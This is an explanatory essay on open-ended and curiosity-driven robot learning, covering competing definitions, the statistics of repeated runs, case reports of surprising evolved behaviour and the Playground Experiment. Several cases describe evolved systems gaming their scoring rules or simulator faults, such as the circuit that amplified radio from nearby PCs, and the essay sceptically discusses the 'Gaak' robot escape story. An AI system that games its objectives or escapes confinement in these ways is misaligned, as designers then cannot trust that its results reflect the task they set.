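# Open-ended robot learning whose outcome its programmers cannot predict

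## What open-ended learning is, and what "unpredicted" can mean

In open-ended learning, a system keeps learning without a fixed task and acquires skills that its designer did not specify. Roboticists have pursued it since about 2000, mostly in developmental robotics, the field of building robots that learn somewhat as infants do, over long periods and from their own activity. Since nobody sets the task, programmers often cannot predict what a particular robot will end up doing, or what signals a group of robots will come to use. People use "unpredicted" for anything from mild surprise to a claim about the limits of computation.

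*How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process* (Oudeyer and Smith, 2016) describes a typical set-up. A four-legged robot, the learner, sits on an infant's play mat near a toy elephant it can grasp with its mouth and a hanging toy it can push with a leg. A second robot nearby imitates any sound the learner makes while looking at it. The learner starts with four kinds of movement (turning the head, opening and closing the mouth while crouching, rocking a leg, and vocalising) and no information about their effects. Its program predicts the consequences of each movement, tracks how fast the prediction errors are falling for each kind of activity, and most often picks the activity where they are falling fastest. Roboticists call this fall in errors "learning progress", and they call a reward that a robot computes from its own learning an "intrinsic motivation". In typical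 runs, the learner ends up handling both toys and vocalising to the other robot, although nobody programmed those aims.

### Three definitions

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) traces the term "open-ended learning" in work on intelligent machines to a 1969 article by A. V. Reader, who argued that humans can master an endless range of tasks, so a machine that imitates a human must also keep learning. Later writers disagreed about what should be open-ended. Researchers in artificial life, who simulate living processes on computers, asked what conditions let evolution keep producing new forms. For Weng and colleagues, around 2000, it was the robot, whose tasks were to be unknown when the programmer wrote the code. By 2022 more than 200 machine-learning papers a year were using the term, and very few defined it.

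Under one definition, from *DREAM Architecture* (Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues, 2020), a robot is capable of open-ended learning if it can learn a task when the designer knows neither the task nor the domain (the surroundings in which the task arises), and if it carries experience over from one learning session to another. In reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, an engineer with a task in mind normally specifies which situations the robot should distinguish, which actions it has and what earns reward. An engineer who does not know the task cannot do this, so the robot must build its own descriptions of situations and actions. In an earlier framework, presented in *Open-Ended Learning* (Doncieux, Filliat and colleagues, 2018), the robot begins with raw sensor values and motor commands and builds a separate set of states and actions for each task it meets.

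In that framework each task still arrives with a reward from outside, which the robot on the play mat never gets. Sigaud and colleagues object that if nobody can anticipate the tasks, nobody can supply their rewards in advance either. They also see no reason why building new representations should be a necessary part of open-ended learning. (Doncieux is one of the authors of this criticism of his own definition.)

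Their alternative definition uses a single property. An observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time t, there is a later time at which the process generates something new from that observer's point of view. The new thing can be a behaviour, a goal or a family of goals, and the observer can be a person or a program that measures novelty. The process must therefore produce infinitely many different things. They admit that the definition includes some dull cases, such as a machine that counts to ever higher numbers, which a naive observer would consider open-ended. The definition also does not require the robot to get better at anything. Nobody can verify directly that a robot meets it, since that would mean watching the robot forever. The best one can do is plot how many new goals the robot has discovered over time and extrapolate. If the curve levels off, the robot is not an open-ended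 learner.

A third definition adds a condition on what the observer can learn. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, imagine a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, which for a robot could be its successive behaviours. An observer who has seen the sequence up to time t uses a statistical model to predict the artifact at a later time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of that prediction, and E for an average over chance. The system is novel if

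∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any future artifact, and there is always a still later one that is harder to predict. The system is learnable if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is open-ended for an observer if its much later artifacts are hard to predict from the early ones alone, but any given artifact gets easier to predict the more of its predecessors the observer has seen. Someone who watched the robot on the play mat for ten minutes and then left could not predict what it does much later, while someone who stayed all morning could predict it better.

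Hughes and colleagues accept that whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Successive versions of AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go, would show nothing novel to an oracle that already knew perfect play, but an average player would find much that was novel until the play became too strange to learn from. They also accept that a system may be open-ended only for a while, as with AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of tasks in a simulated world, whose novelty began to level off after about a month of training. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts their definition over rival ones but notes that it is subjective.

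Random noise on a television screen is a good test of all three, since it is unpredictable in the everyday sense and nobody would call it learning. It fails the test in *DREAM Architecture* at once, because a noisy screen masters no task. Under the definition of Sigaud and colleagues the answer depends on who is watching. A viewer who compares frames pixel by pixel will find practically every one of them new, and a viewer who just sees static will find nothing new after the first second. (Strictly, a screen with finitely many pixels and brightness levels can show only finitely many pictures, so even the pixel-counter runs out eventually. For a black-and-white screen of 100 by 100 pixels the supply is 2 to the power of 10,000.)

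Ordinary noise is learnable, but it fails the third definition because it is not novel. If every pixel on a screen comes from the same uniform distribution, an observer can learn that distribution and then predict the screen as well as anyone could. The screen is not novel because a frame an hour away is no harder to predict than the next one. To get a screen that is novel and unlearnable, Hughes and colleagues imagine a remote control that switches it from time to time to an arbitrary new distribution. Each switch can bring something unfamiliar, and the earlier channels don't help the observer guess the next. Chance alone therefore does not make a robot an open-ended learner. If its motors twitch at random, an observer can't predict the next movement, but soon learns the distribution of its movements and has nothing more to learn.

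In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) argue that even novelty and learnability together are not enough to define open-endedness, because an agent can keep producing novel, learnable behaviour without becoming more capable. They study bandits, which are repeated choices among actions whose rewards the agent does not know. Their measure, the bit-equivalent, is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to pick an action with a given expected reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep the average bit-equivalent of its rewards growing in proportion to time. No environment with a finite number N of actions can be open-ended, because identifying one action never takes more than log N units of information. This definition fixes the weakness they identify, but it requires a reward, and bandits involve no body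 or changing surroundings, so it is not obvious how to apply it to a robot playing with an elephant.

The designer-centred definition is the most useful for experiments because it concerns what people knew when they wrote the program. The other two involve an unlimited future, which an experiment lasting hours or days cannot cover. When experimenters call a robot open-ended, they are mostly describing how they set it up.

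### Four claims that share one word

In its weakest sense, "unpredicted" means that nobody programmed the behaviour. Anyone can check this by reading the code, and it is true of nearly everything a learning system learns, including things its designers fully expected. In the play-mat experiment, the experimenters had hung a toy near the robot and given it a command for rocking its leg, so they were probably not surprised when the leg eventually hit the toy. Somebody also programmed the drive behind the behaviour. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that in curiosity methods, an engineered signal such as prediction error or learning progress still defines what counts as development. *From Language to Drives* (2026), which is about aligning autonomous robots with human purposes, similarly observes that most developmental approaches assume the designer hard-codes the high-level purposes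 or supplies them in a structured form.

A different claim is that the behaviour was unanticipated, meaning that the designers did not expect it, whether or not they could have. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) defines surprise as deviation from the expected and distinguishes it from novelty. If a robot does something for the first time when its designer said it would, the behaviour is novel but not surprising. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, calls surprise a feature of the experimenter's subjective experience and warns that readers may discount a surprise once they have heard the explanation. An experimenter may also overstate a surprise after forgetting a hunch that turned out to be right. The best evidence that behaviour was unanticipated is a forecast written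 before the run, but few experimenters write one.

A still stronger claim is that the designers could not have predicted the behaviour with the knowledge they had. Whether that is true depends on what was available to them, such as the code, the specifications of the body, earlier test results, computing power and time. One could test the claim by giving other engineers the same material and asking them to predict the behaviour. The claim gains some support if they all fail, and is refuted if several of them get it right by reasoning. Hughes and colleagues connect their definition with Knightian uncertainty, the economist Frank Knight's idea of having no quantifiable knowledge about a possible event, as opposed to a risk with known odds. A designer who thinks the robot is equally likely to start with either toy faces a risk, while one who never considered that the robot might "talk" to its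 neighbour faces Knightian uncertainty.

Finally, someone may claim that nobody could predict the behaviour without running the experiment. This claim is about the process itself and covers every possible forecaster, so no number of surprised engineers can establish it. It needs a mathematical argument, of the kind that theorists draw from undecidability and chaos. People often mistake a weaker observation for this claim. Although an algorithm is a list of unambiguous instructions, simple programs can yield complex and surprising results when executed, as *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* notes. That is a good reason to distrust one's reading of a program, but it does not prove that the only way to learn the result is to run it.

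One of these claims rarely implies another. If nobody could have predicted the outcome without a run, then the designers could not have either. But designers can fail to expect something they could have worked out in ten minutes, and they can correctly guess something they had no way to work out. A programming error produces behaviour that somebody literally programmed but nobody expected. An anecdote about an astonished engineer therefore supports the claim that the behaviour was unanticipated, but stronger claims need other evidence.

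### What the prediction is about

Whether the robot's learning is predictable also depends on what one is trying to predict. Someone watching the play mat might predict an individual outcome, meaning what happens in one particular run, such as which toy the robot will master first today. They might instead predict how often, over many runs, the robot masters the elephant before the hanging toy. This is a statistical regularity, a pattern that holds in a stable share of runs even though nobody can predict any single one. They might also predict that the robot will not climb the stairs. That prediction rests on behavioural bounds, the limits that the robot's body, sensors, available actions and surroundings set on anything it could do.

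A programmer may be unable to predict what happens in a single run and still know the general pattern across runs. Oudeyer and Smith report that most runs pass through similar stages in a similar order, but that some robots with the same mechanism and initial parameters swap stages or develop qualitatively different behaviour. Saying "We did not know what the robot would do" is therefore accurate for one run of that experiment but misleading for a batch of them.

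A robot that keeps learning can still have some limits that are known beforehand. The play-mat robot has four kinds of movement, none of which is walking, and curiosity-driven learning cannot add a fifth. In the 2018 framework of Doncieux and colleagues, the robot builds new actions as it goes, but each is made of simpler ones, down to the motor commands. Such limits don't rule out open-ended learning as Sigaud and colleagues define it. They give the example of a machine whose goals are higher and higher speeds that approach its top speed without reaching it. The machine always has a new goal, but it never exceeds a limit that an engineer could have found in the motor's data sheet.

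The list of limits is the weak point because it can be incomplete or go out of date. An engineer who works out what a gripper can pick up may not think of what it can throw, and the surroundings change when someone moves the mat. Bounds based on the number of motors are more reliable because they don't depend on a complete inventory of the room.

### What repeated runs can show

A run is one execution of an experiment from start to finish. A replicate is another run with the same program and set-up, differing only in chance events. In a simulation, these events come from a pseudo-random number generator, a procedure whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting number called the random seed. If the seed, the software and everything else stay the same, the simulation repeats itself exactly, so even an outcome that nobody foresaw can be predicted once it has been seen. Changing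 only the seed gives a replicate. Physical robots are also subject to accidents that no seed controls, such as a foot slipping.

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes ten robots, each trained with a different random seed for the full 60,000 rounds. In the "all curiosity" condition, the average success rate on commands the robots had never practised reached 85.1%. That average describes a regularity across robots, and an eleventh robot might do noticeably better or worse.

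The chance of seeing a behaviour in ten runs, or any number n, depends on its probability p of appearing in each run. If the runs are independent, the chance that it never appears is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Even if it never appears, p may be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which there is only a 5% chance that the behaviour would be absent from all n runs. This is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or very roughly 3/n.

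| | 10 runs | 50 runs | 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing it at least once if p = 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| Chance if p = 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| Chance if p = 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Chance if p = 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 95% upper bound on p if it never appears | 26% | 5.8% | 1.5% |

An experimenter with ten robots will more often than not miss a behaviour that one robot in twenty shows. If none of the ten shows it, the true rate could still be as high as one in four. Seeing none in 200 runs is much stronger evidence that the behaviour is rare. More runs also give a more precise estimate of how common a behaviour is. Three appearances in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, while 60 in 200 narrow the range to roughly 24% to 37%.

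These bounds apply only to a behaviour that somebody named in advance, which is a serious restriction in open-ended learning, where the interesting behaviours are often ones nobody thought to name. If a hundred different odd behaviours each have an independent 1% chance of appearing in a run, about 63% of runs will contain at least one. A better guide to the unnamed behaviours is the number of kinds of outcome that have appeared exactly once. If there are 12 of these after 200 runs, a standard estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, puts the chance that the next run produces a new kind of outcome at 12 in 200, or 6%.

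The figures also apply only to the set-up that produced them. Two hundred simulated runs share one model of the floor, so an error in that model affects them all, and changing the seed will not reveal it. Repeated runs can show that the same program leads to different outcomes and how often each occurs, but not whether a behaviour was foreseeable before anyone had run the program. Once those frequencies are known, the next person to run the experiment can predict them, even if the outcome of a single run is still unpredicted.

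## Reports of robots that surprised their designers

Most of the published evidence that robots do unanticipated things consists of case reports, in which researchers describe something odd that happened when they ran a program. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* presents 32 of them, from the work of more than 50 researchers. In most, the researchers wrote a scoring rule, called a fitness function, and an evolutionary algorithm (a program that copies, varies and selects candidate designs over many generations) searched for designs that scored well. These machines had a fixed task, unlike the robot on the play mat. That makes the surprises easier to examine, because one can compare what the designers asked for with what they got.

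### Four cases

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could recover from a broken leg in under two minutes. Before the robot was damaged, they used a simulator to build a catalogue of gaits. Their search algorithm, MAP-Elites, groups gaits by the share of time each foot touches the ground and keeps the fastest gait found in each group. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), the damaged robot tries a promising gait from this catalogue and revises its predictions of how well the gaits will perform. It repeats this until a gait it has tried exceeds 90% of the best performance it predicts for any gait.

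One cell in the grid was for gaits in which none of the simulated robot's six feet touched the ground. The cell existed because the grid covered every combination of foot contact, and nobody had specifically asked for a way to walk without feet. The team assumed the cell would stay empty, but the search filled it. The video showed the robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The program measured contact by the feet only, and it ignored the first few tenths of a second to judge the settled gait rather than the starting position.

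Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites on a robot arm to collect movements that would bring a small box to as many places on a table as possible. With a working gripper, the search produced grasps and a throw into a basket. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close on command. The arm still found a way to grip the box, where one would naturally expect only clumsy pushing. It pushed the box towards its own base, moved the gripper closer, and swept fast across the table so that the impact forced the fingers open around the box. It could then carry the box to a broad range of positions. The goal specified only where the box went, and the fingers could still move if something hit them hard enough.

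A stranger case involves no robot body at all. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a circuit board on which a computer could connect ten transistors in different patterns by setting switches. Layzell wanted circuits that oscillate steadily at 25 kHz without capacitors, the components that normally help supply the timing. A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so rewarding only oscillation gave the search nothing to start from. He therefore also rewarded the strength of any output, even noise. For signals above 60 Hz the score was

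fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a and f are the average amplitude and frequency over 20 samples taken within about 2 milliseconds, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among those samples, and k is a constant. The fraction is larger when the frequency is steadier, and the last bracket is largest when the frequency is on target.

Ten of the 20 runs produced the oscillators Layzell wanted, to within 1% of the target frequency. Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. An oscilloscope showed weak signals with rapidly changing frequency, and Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuits were apparently amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs, using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial. The scoring formula did not account for where a signal came from, and the waves were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.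 For example, if a signal from a PC averages 20 kHz and its lowest frequency is 90% of its highest, the circuit earns 0.9 × 20/25, or 72%, of the full frequency bonus without generating any oscillation itself.

The last case depended on a fault in a simulator. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells, some of which contract like muscle. To save computing time, their simulator used short time steps for bodies with many cells and longer steps for bodies with few. The search produced robots of only a few cells that vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. During a long step, the bottom cells could sink into the floor before the program detected a collision. The physics engine then pushed them out, and each push gave the robot energy that had no physical source. The researchers increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed the rule for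 the time step.

### Inventions, badly stated goals and faults

One way to sort these cases is to ask whether the behaviour would survive if the score and the physics were corrected. The elbow walk and the forced grip would, since they break no rule of the task, so both are real inventions. The radio would not survive a score that checked whether the circuit made its own signal, so its goal was badly stated. The vibrating robots met a reasonable goal, but their behaviour depended on an error in the floor's physics.

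Karl Sims's 1994 work with simulated creatures is a clearer example of a badly stated goal. He scored the creatures by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement but got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, because falling was fast and the score did not require them to get up again.

Whether a surprise counts as an invention or a failure depends partly on what people wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* places the forced grip among the cases that exploit software or hardware bugs, because the grip undermined the experimenters' intent, although the paper identifies no error in the code. The grip is an invention to somebody who just wants the box moved, but a failure to somebody who disabled the gripper to make the arm safe. A fault can also lead to an invention. In 1996 Moriarty and Miikkulainen noticed that evolution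 was taking five times as long as before to produce controllers for a simulated arm. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached its targets by turning its elbow slowly away and whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round.

The elbow walk and the forced grip show that experts can underestimate what a machine can do. Cully's team assumed that a robot couldn't walk without using its feet, and it seemed that a robot couldn't grasp without a gripper motor. One case is enough to refute such an assumption, even if the behaviour is rare.

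Bird and Layzell argue that physical machines have a further problem that simulations lack. A simulation's programmer must specify every way the surroundings can affect a sensor, but a physical circuit can be affected in ways nobody specified. Some of Layzell's oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while connected to the oscilloscope he was using to measure them. The soft robots show that simulations can still produce surprises, since a programmer can specify an influence by mistake, but that mistake is at least in the code.

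### The robot that left the building

In 2002 the Magna science centre in Rotherham, England, was running an exhibition in which predator robots hunted prey robots and successful strategies were to pass from one generation to the next. Higgens (2002) reported in a newspaper article, *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition*, that one of the 12 robots, Gaak, had escaped. Gaak was no longer in the arena but in a small makeshift paddock when Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor involved in the experiment, left it for 15 minutes. It forced its way out and went down an access slope and through the front door, and a visitor nearly ran it over at the main entrance to the car park. Sharkey said that its ability to navigate out of the building "has surprised us all".

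The report relies on Sharkey, who saw the robot before it left, and the motorist who found it. Neither describes the journey in between, and no technical report or recording of the incident seems to have been published. The Australian newspaper The Age carried the same story, judging by the quotation in lemonodor's blog post *'Thinking' Robot In Escape Bid* (2002), so it is not an independent source.

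*Escape of the Gaak*, a later University of Oxford blog piece about the ethics of war, also expands the story. In its version, the robot finds a gap in a barrier and crosses the car park to the M1 motorway. The piece concludes that learning machines are unpredictable.

Even the 2002 version does not show that Gaak had learned to escape. A robot that drives forward and turns whenever it hits something might also get out of a flimsy pen and down a slope. To attribute the escape to learning, someone would have to put robots with untrained controllers in the same paddock many times, for 15 minutes each, and count how many got out.

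Unusually, Sharkey put his expectations on record before the exhibition opened. In a preview in The Independent, he guessed that the robots would not hunt in packs until they were very evolved and would at first fight each other off to get at the prey. The newspaper expected "fairly sophisticated escape routes", presumably from the predators. Neither mentioned that a robot might leave through the front door, so the incident is decent evidence of unanticipated behaviour, but not of anything stronger.

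### A test for emergence

Researchers in artificial life often call behaviour of this sort "emergent". By 1999 some of them thought that their colleagues were using the word too freely. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test with three conditions:

- Design: the designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its components in a language L1.
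- Observation: an observer who is fully aware of the design describes the overall behaviour of the running system in a language L2.
- Surprise: L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between the interactions and the behaviour is not obvious to the observer.

They add that people are easily surprised, so the test depends on how hard it is for an observer to work out how the design produces the behavior. A robot that follows walls because it combines obstacle avoidance with wall seeking fails, since anyone who knows the two rules can readily deduce the result. Simulated birds that flock by three steering rules passed in 1987, but the same simulation arguably no longer did by 1999, because the technique had become common in computer graphics.

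For the elbow walk, L1 covers joint movements, simulated physics and the measure of foot contact, while L2 contains phrases like "walks on its elbows". The gait passes at first because Cully's team knew the design and were still surprised. But the surprise fades quickly, since anyone who has seen the video can explain in a sentence how a robot moves without using its feet. By the standard of lasting surprise, the gait is a weak pass at best.

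Layzell's ten successful oscillators, by contrast, did what he had asked, but he and Bird found it difficult to clarify exactly how. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the circuit failed to oscillate. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, call this "unsurprising surprise", where the evolved machine works, as the engineer expected, but the engineer cannot fully explain why. They reserve "surprising surprise" for cases that take the observer utterly aback.

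The oscillators also show a weakness in the test. The observer must be fully aware of the design, but the failed simulation suggests that the description of the board left something out, so the surprise may come from an incomplete L1 rather than a difficult link between L1 and L2. This problem will be common with physical robots. The test cannot be applied to Gaak, because the observer was not watching.

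### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The test makes an observer's surprise part of the definition of emergence, which raises the question of whether surprise shows anything about the machine. Ada Lovelace gave a sceptical answer in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. On this view, Cully's team ordered a search of every combination of foot contacts, and the computer carried out the order.

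In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replied to a version of the objection in which a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines surprised him frequently, largely because he had worked out what to expect hastily or not at all. He expected the retort that such surprises come from a creative mental act by the observer and reflect no credit on the machine, and he pointed out that being surprised by a person or a book requires the same mental act. He also identified a fallacy behind the objection, the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

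Turing was right that people don't immediately see every consequence of what they know, so someone can write a program without knowing what it will do. His reply is less effective against Lovelace's actual claim, which was that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. If a machine surprised Turing because he had been careless in his own arithmetic, the surprise does not show that the machine originated anything.

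Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the connections between two light sensors and two wheels on small physical robots that had to drive towards a light. In a well-known textbook solution, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and the researchers wondered whether evolution would find it. Many robots instead spun their way towards the light, and some backed into it. Analysis showed that a very large share of the possible settings produces spinning, while only a tiny share produces the textbook solution, which needs a delicate balance. Anyone who had tried random settings beforehand could have guessed that spinning was likely. The surprise came from the researchers' expectations and faded once they had an explanation. But regardless of what anyone expected, many settings produce spinning, and spinning still worked at motor speeds at which the textbook solution failed.

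Somebody might have predicted the elbow walk by asking which other parts of the robot could touch the floor, and the forced grip by asking whether a closed finger would give way under a blow. The oscillators come closer to being unpredictable for their designer, since a deliberate attempt to model them failed, though a better model might have succeeded.

Turing thought that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, yet still able to some extent to predict its behaviour. Layzell could likewise say what frequency his working circuits would produce, but not how they produced it.

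### The missing denominator

Case reports do not show how common surprises are. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* draws what it calls its "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, received after a call for anecdotes on mailing lists. Nobody knows how many runs produced those 90. If there were 900, one run in ten led to a story worth sending in, but if there were 100,000, only about one in 1,100 did. Individual reports rarely say how often the surprise occurred. For example, Bird and Layzell report that 10 of 20 runs gave working oscillators, but only that "some" circuits picked up radio signals.

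The organisers suggest that evolutionary surprise may be a universal property of complex evolving systems. Their collection cannot support this, because it includes only systems that surprised someone. It does support the claim that surprises have occurred in many laboratories and with many kinds of program.

The anthology contains little but surprises, whereas ordinary research papers leave out many of them. The organisers point out that authors usually report the final, successful experiments as if they had done no others, and that reviewers often punish those who do otherwise. A researcher who fixes a simulator bug, for example, may never mention what the robots did before the fix. Averaging the two sources would therefore not give the true rate of surprises.

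The organisers propose a survey of how often researchers are surprised, but it would still rely on the researchers' recollections. Writing forecasts before the run, which Ronald and colleagues also mention, would avoid this problem. For example, Cully's team could have listed the cells of the catalogue that they expected to stay empty, and the elbow walk would then have counted as one wrong forecast out of a known number.

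## Single robots that choose what to learn

*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes the play-mat experiment, in which a program called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC) rewards the robot for learning progress. The researchers repeated the experiment 200 times in simulation and reported how often the stages they were looking for appeared, whereas most case reports give no count of runs.

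### Why the reward is progress

The simplest way to program curiosity is to make the robot choose the action whose result it predicts worst. This is efficient if the robot can learn everything around it, because a large error then marks something worth practising. But a robot cannot predict many events with the sensors it has. In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004) give the example of a television showing only static, which such a robot would watch for hours. A robot that drives into a wall at speed may also keep crashing without getting better at predicting the bounce, because the bounce depends on details of the wall and the robot's body that its sensors don't pick up.

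Rewarding a fall in error solves this problem, because the error in front of static never falls for long. But if the program compares each error with the one just before it, a robot facing the television could shut its eyes and its error would drop at once, since darkness is easy to predict. It would then open and shut its eyes over and over, earning a reward each time they closed.

IAC avoids this by comparing errors only between similar situations. It compares a prediction made with the eyes shut to earlier predictions made with the eyes shut, finds no improvement and gives no reward.

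### How the program works

The program has to group similar situations itself. It receives only the sensor readings and motor settings, as numbers without labels that distinguish a camera from a leg. At first it treats all situations as one region. Once a region contains more than a certain number of examples (50 in the 2004 version), the program splits it in two at some value of one of the numbers, such as a crouching depth of 0.4. It chooses the split that makes the outcomes within each half as alike as possible. It later splits those halves in the same way, so the regions become finer where the robot has practiced most.

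Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. A single step goes like this:

1. The program draws up a sample of actions the robot could take now and works out which region each would fall into.
2. It usually picks the action whose region has recently shown the most learning progress. With a fixed probability, it picks an action at random instead.
3. The region's predictor looks up the most similar past example in that region and predicts the same outcome.
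4. The robot acts, and the program adds the squared difference between the predicted and actual sensor readings to the region's list of errors.
5. The program recalculates the region's progress, stores the new example and splits the region if it has become too full.

Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006), in *Discovering communication*, give the formula for progress. If e(t) is the latest error in a region, the program first averages it with the θ errors before it:

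⟨e(t)⟩ = [e(t) + e(t − 1) + … + e(t − θ)] / (θ + 1)

Learning progress is the fall in this average over the last τ visits to the region:

L(t) = ⟨e(t − τ)⟩ − ⟨e(t)⟩

Here t counts visits to the region, so time spent elsewhere does not affect it. With the typical settings θ = 25 and τ = 15, the program compares two averages of 26 errors each, with 11 errors in common. The shared errors cancel, so L equals 15/26 times the difference between the mean of the 15 oldest errors and the mean of the 15 newest.

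In a simulation from the 2007 paper, a two-wheeled robot shares a room with a toy. The robot can set the speed of each wheel and the pitch of a sound, and it has to predict how far away the toy will be. Sounds in one band make the toy jump to the robot, so the distance is always about zero, which is easy to learn. Sounds in another band make the toy stand still, so the distance depends on the wheel speeds in a way that takes longer to learn. In the remaining band, the toy moves at random. This table applies the program's calculation to invented errors.

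| | Easy (toy jumps to robot) | Learnable (toy stands still) | Noise (toy moves at random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early on: mean error, oldest 15 → newest 15 | 0.30 → 0.04 | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0.60 → 0.61 |
| Learning progress L | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Later: mean error, oldest 15 → newest 15 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.45 → 0.28 | 0.61 → 0.60 |
| Learning progress L | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Early on, the program mostly picks sounds from the easy band. Later, when it has nothing left to gain there, it moves to the learnable band. The noise produces the largest errors at both times, so a robot that sought out large errors would have gone to the noise and stayed there.

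The simulated robot behaved much like this. It made all kinds of sounds for about 250 steps, then concentrated on the easy band, then on the learnable one, and rarely used the noisy band after the start. Oudeyer and colleagues also compared IAC with random actions over 100 repetitions. At first the robot learned more about the learnable band with random actions, because a third of them fell there while IAC was still selecting easy sounds. But IAC later overtook random actions, and overall the robot learned that band about 2.6 times as fast with IAC.

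The program updates a region's progress only when the robot visits it, so without the random actions in step 2, the robot might never return to a region that looked unpromising early on. Typically, 20% of actions were random in the 2004 paper and 35% in the later papers.

The robot can still choose a noisy region by chance. If the squared errors in that region have a standard deviation of 0.1, chance alone will typically move its L by about 0.02 in either direction. This is harmless while another region has an L of 0.10, but once the robot has learned everything it can, the program has little except these chance variations to base its choice on.

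Other researchers can keep the drive and replace parts of the program around it. In *Category-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Lee, Walker and colleagues combined the drive with neural-network predictors and a different way of forming categories, and applied the result to a physical robot.

### The Playground Experiment

The robot on the play mat was an AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony. The 2007 paper describes a simpler version of the experiment than the one with a second robot and vocal sounds. Five numbers controlled the AIBO's three movements: two angles for turning the head, the strength and angle of a bash with a front leg, and the depth of a crouching bite.

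The robot had three yes-or-no sensors. One detected whether a toy was in view, using black-and-white tags that the researchers had stuck on the toys. Another detected whether something was in the robot's mouth. The third, on its head, detected whether something was swinging in front of it, though people walking past could also set it off. The robot could therefore detect that it had hit the hanging toy only if it was facing the toy, so most random movements had no effect that it could detect.

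Each action took about a second, and a run lasted nearly a day. Oudeyer and colleagues plotted how often the robot used each movement, where it was looking and how often it succeeded. Peaks in these curves show periods in which it concentrated on one activity. In the run they describe in detail, the robot began with a mixture of everything and then went through these periods:

- A: looking around, without biting or bashing
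- B: biting in all directions
- C: bashing, without looking at any particular toy
- D: looking around the edges of one toy, so that it went in and out of view
- E and F: biting the toy it could bite, often successfully
- G: bashing the hanging toy, often successfully

They point out that the activities first appeared in order of complexity. Looking involves two numbers, biting three and bashing four. Someone who knew the program could have made a fair guess at the order by counting the numbers.

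The designers had also built in a good deal:

- the three movements, including the coordination of motors that each one needs
- sensors suited to what the toys could do
- toys within reach, each of which responded to one of the movements
- the drive for learning progress, and the settings for averaging, splitting and random actions
- a pause after each action, long enough for the hanging toy to stop swinging

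The programmers did not tell the robot which movement worked on which toy, or even that turning its head affected what it saw. They did not set an order of activities or define categories such as "biting things". The program rewarded the robot only for getting better at predicting its sensor readings, not for a successful bite or hit as such.

But the sensors severely limited what the robot could learn. It could detect only visible toys, bites and swinging objects, so it could learn to predict hardly anything else. Some success with the toys was therefore expected. The repetitions measured the order and timing of the robot's activities, which were less obvious beforehand.

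### Two hundred repetitions

Oudeyer and colleagues ran the physical robot several times. The curves differed in detail, but some regularities seemed to recur. Two hundred day-long runs would have taken more than half a year, so they built a simulation. They let the real robot perform several thousand actions, recorded the sensor readings after each one, and trained a statistical model to predict the readings from the action. They then connected the curiosity program to this model instead of the robot.

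To compare the runs, the researchers defined a peak by its height and width and asked the same set of questions about each run. The most demanding was whether the run contained the complete sequence. For this, the robot had to concentrate first on looking, then on biting and bashing, which could come in either order or overlap. It also had to concentrate on biting in the wrong way before biting the right toy, and likewise for bashing.

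The complete sequence appeared in 68 of 200 runs (34%). Without the requirement about looking, most runs matched the sequence. In a large majority of runs, the robot concentrated on biting before it concentrated on bashing. It reached a period of frequent successful biting in all 200 runs and a period of frequent successful bashing in 156 (78%).

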